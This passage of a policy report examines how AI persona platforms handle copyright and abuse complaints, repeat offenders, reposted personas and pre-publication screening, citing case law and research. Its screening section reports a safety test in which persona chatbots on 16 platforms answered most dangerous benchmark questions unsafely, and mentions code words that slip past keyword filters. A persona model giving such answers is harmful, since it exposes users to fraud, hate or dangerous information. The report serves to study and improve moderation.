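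Counter-notices are rarer still on most services. Only one of the hosts and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues questioned received more than a handful a year. Hosts said users knew little about copyright and found the legal language frightening. Users also had to give their name and address to the person who had complained about them, and one host had seen allegedly abusive ex-husbands send false notices to get their ex-wives' addresses. Other hosts thought the wait of 10 to 14 days made counter-notices useless. In October 2008, for instance, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign videos after receiving copyright notices shortly before the presidential election.

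For many people, even those who did nothing wrong, waiting for a penalty to expire is also easier than swearing a legal statement. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* explains that a strike, the penalty mark on an account, expires after 90 days if the user completes a short copyright course.

In a survey by Jon Penney, described by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing than others. Penney's survey asked about imaginary cases, while a French government survey asked about real ones. Among French internet users who had had an upload blocked, 58% had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. The two surveys covered different people and procedures, but the difference in their results suggests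 that users will object if doing so is easy and doesn't look like the start of a lawsuit.

In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected 76% of the counter-notices it received without forwarding them to the claimant, because they lacked required details or didn't explain the user's right to the material. One typical invalid reason was that the uploader had credited the owner. Many of these refusals must have been correct, but Shokin's experience suggests that some people with a good case fail because they don't know what to write.

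Copyright owners complain that dishonest users can abuse counter-notices. One owner told Urban and colleagues that it had received seven counter-notices in two years, after sending Google nearly 9,000 notices. Two corrected the owner's mistakes, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that knew the owner wouldn't sue them there. A simpler appeal process would also help dishonest users, so a platform still needs someone to read the appeals.

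### Satire, rivals and organised reporting

All of these weaknesses carry over to personas, and some get worse. Suppose a user creates a persona that mocks a politician, and the politician's staff report it as impersonation. The persona uses the politician's real name and picture, so a hurried moderator has an obvious reason to delete it. The decision should depend on whether a visitor would take the persona for the real person or for an authorised version. A persona whose card says "parody" and makes the joke plain should usually stay up. However, the model might invent a believable statement about tax policy during a chat, and someone could share a screenshot of it without the label. A parody notice that stays visible in the chat would deal with this better than deletion. Wrongly removed personas also need to be restored quickly, because two weeks offline could cover the end of an election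 campaign.

Rivalry between creators is also likely to produce false reports. A few personas get most of the traffic, so removing a popular one could send many visitors to a similar one. A rival could copy the persona's card, claim to have written it first and report the original. The platform can check its records of when both cards were created and edited, which gives it better evidence than a video site has when a work first appeared elsewhere. The dates aren't conclusive, though, because the real author may have published the card on another site first.

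Organised groups can exploit any rule that hides a persona after a fixed number of reports. If the number is ten, ten members of a chat server can hide any persona they like. A better rule counts independent evidence. Twenty identical complaints about a persona's replies, from accounts that never talked to it, should carry less weight than one complaint with a matching chat in the platform's records. This test doesn't suit complaints about the card itself. Drew Crecente, for example, didn't need to chat with the imitation of his murdered daughter before objecting to it.

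### Replies that nobody can reproduce

Complaints about a persona's replies are the hardest to judge fairly. Screenshots are easy to fake, and some platforms let users edit a persona's messages, so even a real screenshot may show text the model didn't generate.

Repeating the conversation helps to confirm a complaint but is a poor way to disprove one. Suppose a persona gives a dangerous answer in 5% of similar chats. A moderator who tries 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no dangerous answer. If the rate is 1%, the chance is about 82%. A moderator who rejects complaints after 20 clean attempts would dismiss a large share of true ones.

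| Rate of the harmful reply | Chance of missing it in 20 attempts | Chance of missing it in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% |

The platform's log is much better evidence. It can show what the model wrote, whether anyone edited it, and whether the user had repeatedly pushed the persona towards that answer. If the log confirms the reply, the moderator still has to decide whether the creator's instructions caused it. A creator whose card doesn't mention self-harm shouldn't receive a strike because the platform's model gave bad advice. The platform can send the creator a short description of the problem and the relevant lines of the card without revealing the reporter's conversation.

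### The Warner and Disney removals

The two best-known mass removals on Character.AI concerned fan fiction, and neither was clearly wrongful. In late 2024, Character.AI removed personas from DC comics, *Looney Tunes*, *Harry Potter* and *Game of Thrones*, some of which had received millions of chats. Warner Bros. Discovery holds film rights to all four. Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI didn't say whether Warner had asked for the removals, only that the personas broke copyright law or its own policies.

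The statutory right to have material restored after a counter-notice applies when a host removes it because of a copyright notice. If Character.AI acted on its own initiative under its terms of service, creators had only whatever appeal the company chose to offer. A creator who doesn't know why material was removed can't tell which procedure to use.

Disney's September 2025 letter combined its child-safety allegations with complaints about copyright and damage to its brand, according to the OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm*, a collection of machine-written summaries of news reports. The characters included Mickey Mouse and figures from Marvel and *Star Wars*.

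Disney and Warner probably had good copyright claims against many of these personas. American courts protect distinctive characters as well as the books and films they appear in, and a persona that imitates Mickey Mouse as closely as possible has a weak claim to fair use. But a platform can't judge every persona from one letter, because copyright doesn't protect a name by itself, and a persona that parodies Darth Vader has a better defence than one that copies him. At least a quarter of Character.AI's personas belonged to a known fandom, so a platform that removes every persona with a matching name can delete a lot of lawful writing along with the infringing copies.

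The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) supports automated removal for an unambiguous pirated copy, but not when someone has to judge whether the complaint is valid. A persona that uses a film still as its picture is close to a pirated copy, while one that puts a minor character into a new story requires judgment. A platform could remove the picture immediately and give the creator a few days to explain or change the text.

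When a complaint raises several issues, the platform should decide each one separately. Deleting the persona cards could settle Disney's copyright claim, but not its allegations about the chatbots' replies.

### What users lose

Wrongful removal also affects people who never receive a notice. When Character.AI removed a group of personas in October 2024, it said users would also lose their chat histories with those personas. A user who has told one persona about their life for months can't rebuild those conversations, even if the creator rewrites the deleted card.

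Research on other companion apps suggests that this loss can be serious for some users. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks surveyed users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief. Some described the closure as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

Changing a persona can hurt users even if the platform doesn't delete it. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika after it removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Many users felt their companion had become somebody else, and those users were more likely to mourn it. Swapping a platform's model or adding strict new filters may therefore cause some of the same distress as deleting personas.

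The participants in both studies had one long-term companion, and many had chosen an app made for relationships. Most persona users would probably care much less about losing one, since the typical persona gets few interactions. The findings apply best to the small group who return to the same persona every day. That group may include lonely or suicidal people, who could be in danger if the persona suddenly disappeared.

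A platform shouldn't keep an unlawful persona because users are attached to it, and it must immediately remove one that grooms a child, even if the child loves it. But when the problem is a film studio's copyright, the platform can treat regular users more gently by telling them why the persona has gone, letting them download their old chats unless the chats are themselves unlawful, and offering a way to reach a person for support. These steps cost little and don't require the persona to stay online. If the removal turns out to be wrong, the platform should restore both the persona's card and the chats, so it needs to keep them until the time for appeal has run out.

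### A fairer procedure

Checking who sends a notice does a lot to prevent lies but much less to prevent mistakes. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged 6.2% of requests through its open web form to be abusive, compared with about 1% for a matching tool with limited access and close to zero for a form reserved for large companies. In the main sample of Urban and colleagues, members of Google's programme for trusted senders made more than 95% of the requests, but about one request in 25 still targeted the wrong work.

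A persona platform could handle notices from verified senders faster but check a random selection of them every month. A studio that reported too many unrelated personas would lose this faster handling until it fixed its software. Everyone else would still need an open form, because someone like a grieving parent can't join a corporate programme before reporting a persona. The platform could confirm these senders' email addresses, ask for a short explanation, and require identity documents only when the claim depends on who the sender is.

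Creators need to know which rule they supposedly broke, which part of the card is at issue, who complained (if the law allows disclosure), and whether a person or a program made the decision. They also need a form that helps them answer. For claims about AI-made likenesses on YouTube, Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that uploaders can now choose from four set grounds of dispute, and that a blocked video brings no strike against the account. For personas, the choices could include "this is parody", "I have permission", "this isn't the character they named" and "the card didn't cause that reply". Withholding the strike until the appeal ends would also prevent one false notice from closing an account.

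Deadlines should apply to the complainant as well as the creator. In 2022 YouTube cut the time a Content ID claimant has to answer an appeal from 30 days to seven. The claim lapses if the claimant misses that deadline. A persona platform could use the same rule for complaints under its own policies and restore the card if the complainant doesn't reply within a week. The rule couldn't apply to valid copyright counter-notices, which follow the statute's slower timetable, and the platform should never restore a sexual image of a child because a complainant missed a deadline.

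| Complaint | While the case is open | If the complainant doesn't answer an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Remove the material promptly and keep a stored copy | Follow the statutory timetable |
| Sexual image of a child, or an intimate image without consent | Remove at once | Keep it down; staff decide |
| Impersonation of a private person | Hide from search and block new chats | Staff decide, because the victim may be afraid to reply |
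| Parody of a public figure | Keep it up with a clear label | Close the complaint |
| Harmful replies | Check the log and restrict the persona if the log supports the complaint | Staff decide from the log |

The last safeguard is to suspend people who abuse the system, as the Digital Services Act already requires of larger platforms. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools. Before suspending anyone, a platform should distinguish bad faith from confusion. YouTube rejected about as many requests for ordinary defects as for abuse, and someone who reports a real harm on the wrong form needs directions to the right one. A sender who backdates a card, invents an identity or keeps reporting the same lawful persona after several clear refusals should be suspended. Suspended senders should still have an emergency route for reporting child abuse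 or threats to life, because someone who has lied about copyright may still report a real emergency.

Urban and colleagues also recommend changing the law to make senders swear that the infringement claim itself is accurate, abolish the mandatory wait before restoration, make it easier to win damages for false notices, and put all notices in a searchable public archive. A persona platform could adopt most of these ideas in its own rules without waiting for Congress. It could publish how many complaints it rejects, how many removals it reverses and how long each reversal takes, so that outsiders could see how often it deletes lawful personas.

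## Personas that come back and creators who repeat

After a correct removal, the same persona can come back, from the same account or someone else's, or its creator can publish a different persona that also breaks the rules. Closing the creator's account doesn't remove copies that other people have kept, and software that recognises the old card won't recognise a new one on another subject. A platform therefore needs separate tools for accounts and for cards. American copyright law has long had a rule about accounts, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court removed much of the reason to follow it.

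### The repeat-infringer rule before 2026

The safe harbor requires a repeat-infringer policy, but the statute doesn't define "repeat infringer" or specify how much effort is reasonable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* (2020) describes two decades of rulings in which judges mostly left those choices to the companies.

In *Corbis v. Amazon* (2004), a seller whose account Amazon had closed kept opening new ones. Amazon still won because the copyright owner hadn't shown that Amazon had a better, reasonable way to keep the seller out. In a 2009 case, the video site Veoh closed accounts only after a second notice, even if the first had listed several infringements, and it didn't count alerts from its own matching software. The judge accepted both practices. The most generous ruling, in 2018, concerned Motherless, a pornography site whose operator worked alone and had no written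 policy on repeat infringers. The Ninth Circuit accepted his "unsystematic and casual" approach, partly because he had closed between 1,320 and 1,980 accounts. A dissenting judge objected that nobody knew how many repeat infringers he had missed.

Companies generally lost only when they had made little effort to stop repeat infringers. Grande Communications, an internet provider, closed no accounts in six and a half years despite receiving more than a million notices. Escape Media, which ran the music site Grooveshark, dismissed more than 90% of the notices it received over two years as defective. It also took away infringers' uploading rights when it should have closed their accounts.

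Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, had a longer series of penalties. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Cox described it this way:

1. After the second notice about an account, Cox sent the subscriber a warning.
2. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded.
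3. If notices kept coming, it suspended the service until the subscriber phoned and heard a warning.
4. After 13 notices, the subscriber could lose the service altogether.

In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that Cox had not reasonably carried out this policy, partly because it automatically reactivated accounts it had closed, so Cox lost its safe harbor. The court also held that a user can be a "repeat infringer" without a judge having found them liable, so a platform can close an account over accusations alone. More than a quarter of the requests that Urban and colleagues checked were of questionable validity, so a platform that counts notices without reading them will probably close some innocent creators' accounts.

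The U.S. Copyright Office thought the courts had been too lenient for the rule to deter anyone. It particularly disliked the Motherless ruling because users can't adjust their behaviour to a policy they have never seen. It suggested that Congress watch the case law and consider new legislation if the burden on copyright owners stayed high.

### Cox v. Sony

Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018. Their contractor, MarkMonitor, had traced illegal copying to particular internet connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. In that period, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. It couldn't use the safe harbor for those years, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court cancelled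 the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

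- **Inducement.** The company actively encouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, two software companies had marketed their file-sharing programs as tools for copying music and films.
- **A service "tailored to infringement".** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder didn't meet this description in 1984, because people could use it to record a programme and watch it later.

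A company is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows to be infringing. Sony objected that the safe harbor would then have no effect, since Congress must have assumed that such companies could be liable. Thomas replied that the safe harbor only adds a defence. Under the statute, failing to qualify for it doesn't count against a company's other defences.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but for a narrower reason. She would have let copyright owners argue that a company had aided and abetted infringement. She thought Cox had not done so, because a notice identified only a connection, which a household or a university dormitory might share, and Cox didn't know who had used it to infringe. She wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Under that rule, a provider could knowingly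 sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another provider had cut them off for piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing under such a rule.

Her point about incentives is hard to answer, because a provider that closes an account loses a paying customer. Before the ruling, keeping that customer could cost the provider up to $150,000 for each infringed work, but for a company like Cox that risk has almost gone. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could investigate whether companies stop complying and, if they do, make some of the safe harbor's conditions compulsory. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, says Congress probably could not agree on a bill.

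*Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) calls the ruling "a welcome corrective for copyright law". Disconnecting a family from the internet because one member downloaded songs is also a severe penalty, much harsher than stopping someone from publishing personas.

### How much of the ruling applies to a persona host

The majority in *Cox* wrote about "the provider of a service", a phrase broad enough to include a persona platform. The Congressional Research Service expects similar questions to arise over social media, online shops and generative AI. After *Cox*, a studio's claim for contributory infringement would probably fail if it showed only that a platform knew a creator kept copying the studio's characters and left the account open.

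The studio would also struggle to show that a general persona site is tailored to infringement. Even by the looser of Lee and Joseph's counts, nearly half of Character.AI's personas fell outside any known fandom, and many fan personas may be lawful. The test also depends on what a service can do rather than what most people do with it. The maker of the Betamax won even though a lower court had called infringement the machine's most conspicuous or major use. A site that offered only exact imitations of film characters would be at more risk, but few platforms are that narrow.

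Inducement is a more realistic danger. Cox sold access to the whole internet without promoting particular content, but a persona platform chooses which personas to put on its homepage and what to advertise. If it advertised chats with Darth Vader, or gave creators a template for copying a studio's character, the studio would have evidence that the platform encouraged infringement. The platform's marketing could therefore create liability that answering notices promptly wouldn't remove.

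A persona host also knows much more than Cox did. It can see which account wrote a card, read the card and remove it without cutting anybody off from the internet. This knowledge isn't enough for liability under the majority's rule, but under Sotomayor's approach it could help a studio show that the host had aided infringement.

The *Cox* ruling doesn't affect two other kinds of copyright claim, vicarious liability and direct infringement. Under vicarious liability, a company must pay if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. Courts have applied this doctrine to the owners of venues where musicians gave infringing performances. Cox escaped it in the appeals court because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. A persona host supervises its site far more closely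 than Cox supervised its network. If unlicensed film characters attract paying subscribers or advertising, a studio could argue that the host profits directly. A studio can also sue the host for direct infringement, which is copying the host does itself, if the model writes out protected text.

Persona hosts still have some reason to keep their repeat-infringer policies, which cost little compared with even one lawsuit. The safe harbor can protect hosts against direct claims over stored cards, which *Cox* doesn't affect, though it excludes hosts that profit from infringement they control. In a note to clients, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis likewise advises online services to keep policies that effectively discourage infringement.

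Section 512 and *Cox* concern copyright. Section 512 never required a platform to close the account of someone who kept publishing personas of murdered teenagers, and *Cox* doesn't change that. *Cox* also doesn't affect the duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

### What strikes can achieve

A strike system can prevent only a creator's later offences, and most offenders may not have any. Shen and colleagues found 2,051 misused GPTs in OpenAI's store, made by 1,634 builders, 92% of whom had made only one of them. Only 417 of the misused GPTs, or 20%, were therefore a builder's second or later. Closing every account at its first offence, before the builder could make another GPT, would have prevented at most those 417. One builder who made 97 in four hours accounts for 96 of them, and a system that waits for reports is unlikely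 to have stopped that person in time.

The real share could be higher, because some people may have used several accounts and the researchers counted only the GPTs they found. Persona creators may also differ from people who build tools. But a platform shouldn't expect strikes to prevent most violations.

A strike system takes even longer to remove an offender when the platform catches few violations. If the platform catches each bad persona with probability *q* and closes an account after *s* strikes, a persistent offender will publish an average of *s*/*q* bad personas before losing the account.

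| Strikes before closure | Platform catches half of bad personas | Platform catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 13, as at Cox | 26 | 130 |

Cutting the limit from three strikes to one therefore helps less than raising the share of bad personas caught from a tenth to half. A one-strike rule also makes each mistaken removal much more harmful to the creator.

Strikes should work best on creators with something to lose. Character.AI's ten most followed creators had each made between 100 and 700 personas, so a warning that puts such a collection at risk is a serious threat. But someone who opened a free account an hour ago to mock a classmate can open another. This limits the value of strikes less than it might seem, because established creators probably attract a large share of the visitors.

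Cox's 98% figure, if it is right, suggests that a warning is enough for most people. But the figure comes from a litigant and covers only detected infringement. Some subscribers may have learned to hide their copying, and others might have stopped without a warning. A persona platform could easily test the effect by sending some first-time offenders a clear explanation of the rule and others only the standard removal message, then comparing how many in each group offend again.

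Strikes should count warnings that a creator has ignored. If a platform removes 40 *Harry Potter* personas from one account on the same afternoon, the creator has had no chance to learn from the first removal, so one strike is fairer than 40. Veoh similarly counted several infringements in a single notice as one. Creators should lose their accounts at once for some offences, such as publishing a persona of a sexualised child.

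For lesser offences, a platform could withdraw a creator's right to publish but let them keep their private chats. This stops them from reaching strangers without taking away a companion they may rely on. This penalty is risky as the final step for repeated copyright infringement, because the court in *Escape Media* wanted accounts closed. A platform can use it freely for breaches of its own rules.

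### Why removed files came back

The best evidence on copies comes from film and music piracy. *Clickonomics* (Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues, 2013) examines file hosts such as Megaupload and Rapidshare, where people stored large files and shared the links on other sites. The researchers collected links from two sites that listed almost only pirated material and, over 12 months in 2011 and 2012, repeatedly checked whether more than 1.4 million of the linked files were still online.

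On most hosts, over half of the files lasted more than 30 days. Many deletions came in the first three to five days, probably because copyright owners searched for new links and reported them quickly. Deletions then slowed, and some later ones were probably automatic, because hosts discarded free users' files after a fixed period. The hosts didn't give reasons for deletions, so the study can't show exactly how many resulted from notices.

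Removing one file also made little difference to whether people could get the film. In March 2012 the median work on one of the listing sites had 43 links, spread over a median of 16 hosts. A service called Undeadlink automatically uploaded a file again when a host deleted it. A determined pirate needs only one surviving copy, so copyright owners would have to remove them all. If they had a 95% chance of removing each of 43 copies within a month, and each removal were independent, they would succeed only 11% of the time (0.95^43). The true figure would be higher, because someone who finds one copy often finds others.

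When the file host Hotfile began deleting repeat infringers' accounts in February 2011, uploads to it fell sharply, but links to other hosts increased. Lauinger and colleagues conclude that such policies moved piracy elsewhere without reducing the total. Blocking a website can have the same result. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) found that blocking a single piracy site in 2012 sent users to other piracy sites and didn't increase their use of legal ones. Blocking several sites worked better, apparently because people had to spend more effort finding and learning to use a replacement.

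A persona is even easier to repost than a film, since its card is only a picture and a few pages of text. But film pirates had a stronger motive, because some hosts paid them for traffic. Wupload paid up to $40 per thousand downloads, while most persona creators earn nothing. A copied card also starts without the original's followers, search ranking or chat histories, so removing a popular persona can cut its audience for a long time even if somebody reposts it the same day. Cutting the audience helps least when the harm doesn't depend on one, as with a persona of a dead child.

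### Recognising a persona that someone has rewritten

Copyright owners usually propose a stay-down duty to deal with files that return after removal. The Authors Guild, for example, proposed that a host should lose its safe harbor unless it takes reasonable steps to remove every infringing copy it can recognise from details the owner supplied. Participants in the U.S. Copyright Office's study objected that software can't tell whether a copy is licensed or fair use, and that a compulsory filter would favour large companies that already own one. Several added that matching works well for whole films and songs but poorly for text and pictures on personal blogs, which are much closer to persona cards. The Office advised Congress not to adopt a general stay-down duty without much more research.

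A platform can compare cards in several ways. An exact fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files give the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. An image fingerprint still matches after someone resizes or compresses the picture. Name matching looks for words on a list, and a looser version also accepts small differences in spelling. Matching by meaning uses a language model to turn each card into a list of numbers, so that cards about the same thing get similar numbers even if they share few words. Staff can also keep a short record of the person concerned, including details such as their age, home town and life events, and use it to decide whether a new card depicts them.

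Take an invented case. Anna Reeve was murdered at 17, and a stranger made a persona from her name and school photograph that offered to describe her death. The platform removed it after her father complained. Four more cards then appear:

- a stranger reposts the original card unchanged;
- another writes a new version called "Ana Reeves", with a different photograph and different wording;
- a living singer who is also called Anna Reeve makes a persona of herself;
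- Anna's sister makes a memorial persona with the same school photograph, meant for the family and based on happy memories.

The platform should block the first two. It should leave the singer alone and probably allow the memorial if the close family agrees. These are the results to expect from each method:

| Method | Exact repost | "Ana Reeves" | Singer | Sister's memorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
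| Exact fingerprint of the whole card | Caught | Missed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Image fingerprint | Caught | Missed | Allowed | **Wrongly blocked** |
| Exact name | Caught | Missed | **Wrongly blocked** | **Wrongly blocked** |
| Name with loose spelling | Caught | Caught | **Wrongly blocked** | **Wrongly blocked** |
| Meaning | Caught | Probably caught | Probably allowed | May be **wrongly blocked** |
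| Record of the person, checked by staff | Caught | Caught if software flags it | Allowed | Allowed once the family confirms |

The exact fingerprint is the only automatic method that avoids wrongly blocking anyone, but a stranger can defeat it in seconds. The methods that catch the rewritten card also raise questions that software can't settle. Nothing in the sister's card proves that she is Anna's sister, and a malicious stranger could also write "in loving memory". The platform could ask the father, since he made the original complaint. If he objects and she insists, the platform has to handle a family dispute, and keeping the persona private while the family decides would do the least harm.

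A sensible system would block exact reposts automatically and send cards with only a similar name or meaning to a human reviewer. Character.AI's users create hundreds of thousands of personas a day, so a method that wrongly flagged one card in a thousand would produce hundreds of false alarms daily. Staff could reduce them by flagging a card only when it shows two signs, such as a similar name and a mention of the murder.

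The list of removed personas should also record why the platform removed each one. If a Darth Vader parody was removed only because its picture was a film still, the same text with the creator's own drawing may be lawful. But a new picture doesn't solve the problem if the platform removed a persona for imitating a murdered girl.

None of these methods can detect a card reposted on another company's site unless the companies share their lists. Platforms could exchange image fingerprints without exchanging the pictures, but a record that identifies a murder victim is more sensitive, and her family should decide whether other companies receive it. The piracy research suggests that such cooperation would be worthwhile even if some sites refused, because people who want the persona would have to search harder.

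### What European law allows

European law goes further than American law in requiring stay-down, but it also limits how much a government or court can demand. The Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring repeats a ban in a directive from 2000. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), the European Union's Court of Justice cited the earlier ban in refusing a music rights society's request that a social network filter everything its users stored. The court had allowed narrower orders a year earlier, in *L'Oréal v. eBay*, when it ruled that national courts can order a marketplace to prevent further infringements as well as end existing ones.

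*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019) explains how narrow such an order must be. A Facebook user had insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, in terms that the Austrian courts found defamatory. The Court of Justice held that a national court can order a host to remove identical posts, whoever published them. The order can also cover posts with an equivalent meaning, if the message is essentially unchanged and the court has specified what to look for, such as the person's name. The differences must be small enough that the host can rely on automated searches and doesn't have to assess for itself whether the new post is unlawful.

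If a court found the original Anna Reeve persona unlawful, its order could certainly cover the exact repost. It could probably also cover "Ana Reeves" if it listed likely spellings and described the forbidden message. The memorial would fall outside the order because someone would have to judge whether the new message was lawful. The ruling concerned court orders, so a complaint from Anna's father wouldn't create the same duty by itself.

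For copyright, Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive creates a stay-down duty that applies without a court order. It covers services that organise and promote copyrighted material uploaded by users for profit, and for which giving the public access to large amounts of that material is a main purpose or one of the main purposes. Such a service is liable for unlicensed uploads unless it can show that it made its best efforts to get permission, made its best efforts to keep out specific works that owners had told it about, and, after a notice, promptly removed works and made its best efforts to stop them from returning. A service that is less than three years old in the EU and has an annual turnover below €10 million has to try to prevent returns only if it averages more than 5 million visitors a month.

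It is unclear whether a persona platform is covered. The platform could argue that people come to talk to a model, not to view what other users have uploaded. A studio could answer that the site also displays millions of cards, many with copied pictures, and earns money by promoting them.

Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the most contested parts of Article 17, arguing that they forced platforms to filter uploads and so violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that large services would in practice need automatic filters, and that these restrict expression. It still upheld the article because the directive protects quotation, criticism and parody, gives users a way to complain, and rules out general monitoring. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate users' rights. A state also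 can't require a service to block material if the service would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the material infringes.

Under this ruling, a platform could reasonably be required to block an exact copy of a film still that Disney had identified. It couldn't be required to block every card that mentions Darth Vader, because some are parodies and the name alone isn't enough to tell which. The legal limit is therefore close to the technical one. European law can require the matching that software does reliably, but recognizing a reworded persona usually takes a person's judgment.

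These limits apply to what states and courts can demand. Under the Digital Services Act, a host also doesn't lose its immunity merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, in good faith and with care. A platform can therefore compare every new card with its list of removed personas and have staff read the close matches, even where no court could order it to.

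## Screening personas before publication and protecting the conversation

A platform has to judge each new card on its own content, because a list of removed personas can't stop a harmful one that nobody has seen before. Since a harmless card can still lead to a harmful chat, the platform also has to control what the model writes. The available checks start while the creator is typing the card and continue through every later conversation.

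### Word and name lists

The cheapest check compares each field of the card with a list of forbidden words and names. It costs almost nothing per persona and gives the creator an immediate result, and staff can add a murder victim's name within minutes of a news report. However, it matches only spelling, without regard to meaning.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, confirmed that Character.AI used a basic keyword filter against slurs and profanity, but they still found a persona described as a "pedophile". It was still up several months after they reported it. The word may have been missing from the list, or the filter may not have covered that field. Either fault is easy to fix. The failure to act on the report is more worrying, unless a moderator had decided that the persona was a legitimate villain.

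Longer blocklists flag more harmless persona cards. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 personas and found that many of the romantic ones involved violence or unequal power between the persona and the user. A list that included "kidnap" or "obey" would flag many personas in this popular genre but miss code words such as "Ed Sheeran". Outright blocking suits only the few terms with no legitimate use and the names of private people whom the platform has agreed to protect. Any other match is better treated as one clue for the next check.

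### Unsafe answers on 16 platforms

A classifier, software that sorts items into groups, can weigh the whole card. Wei and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of a classifier for personas. They first measured how personas answered dangerous questions, then tried to predict the worst personas from their cards.

The researchers chose 100 popular personas on each of 16 platforms and another 100 at random from each platform's default listing, for a total of 3,200. Each persona got 50 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of safety tests, so each group of 100 covered the same 5,000 questions. The questions fell into 16 categories, including fraud, hate, manipulation and dangerous information. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row because some personas begin with a fixed reply. The model MD-Judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, with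 3 or more counted as unsafe.

The personas gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, with rates from just under 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, averaged 17.7%, and all stayed below 25%. Personas that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the questions on that subject.

The questions came from the hardest part of the collection, so 65.1% isn't the rate in ordinary chats. The general-purpose models also answered without playing a character, so the gap reflects both role-play and the platforms' own models. MD-Judge made mistakes too, agreeing with human reviewers on 85% of 500 sampled answers. None of this is likely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

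Some kinds of persona did worse than others on the same platform:

| Persona | Unsafe answers compared with the platform's average |
|---|---|
| Sex worker, villain, criminal or adult content creator | more than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 13 points higher |
| The user's enemy | 8 points higher |
| Dislikes the user | 5 points higher |
| The user's friend | 4 points lower |
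| Child | 10 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about 10 points lower |

Popular personas were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms may have less incentive to improve safety if doing so makes their most attractive personas duller.

The platform mattered more than the persona. The best and worst platforms were 41 points apart, and a humble persona on an average platform would still answer about 55% of these questions unsafely.

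### Predicting trouble from the card

To build the classifier, Wei and colleagues had a language model label each persona's occupation, personality, relationship to the user and other traits from its name, tags, description and opening scene. They added the persona's popularity and whether the platform allowed it to produce adult content. The best of six standard methods identified the less safe personas with an F1-score of 0.81.

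The F1-score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged personas that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe personas that the classifier flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low value on either measure pulls the score down.

A platform should expect worse than 0.81 in practice. The researchers left out every persona between the average and one standard deviation above it, which would be about a third of them if the scores followed a bell curve. A working system would also have to classify those borderline personas. The personas labeled "safer" were only better than average in a group that failed most of the questions. The classifier also uses popularity data, which a new persona doesn't have.

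The methods were worse at identifying particular harms. In nine of the 16 categories no method reached 0.67, and the best score for defamation was 0.56. A moderator would often know that a card looked risky but not which harm to look for. The researchers propose gentler uses, such as warning labels, search filters and advice to creators while they write. These fit the evidence better than automatic rejection because a mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken rejection.

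### Gender and age as signs of risk

The classifier's inputs also included the persona's gender, age, race and appearance. "Female", "young adult" and "overweight" were among the features that most affected its overall predictions. Yet Wei and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between female, male and non-binary personas, and the link between gender and safety came from personas to which gender doesn't apply. A platform that used such a classifier could delay one creator's card and approve another's because their female characters had different body types.

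Age is a more dangerous signal because it can mislead the classifier about some of the worst personas a platform can host. Child personas gave fewer unsafe answers than other age groups, so a classifier trained on these results could rate them as low risk. But the test used general questions, which don't measure the harm of sexualised child personas like those Graphika found on Chub AI. A platform needs a separate rule that checks for signs of a minor combined with sexual content, whatever the general risk score.

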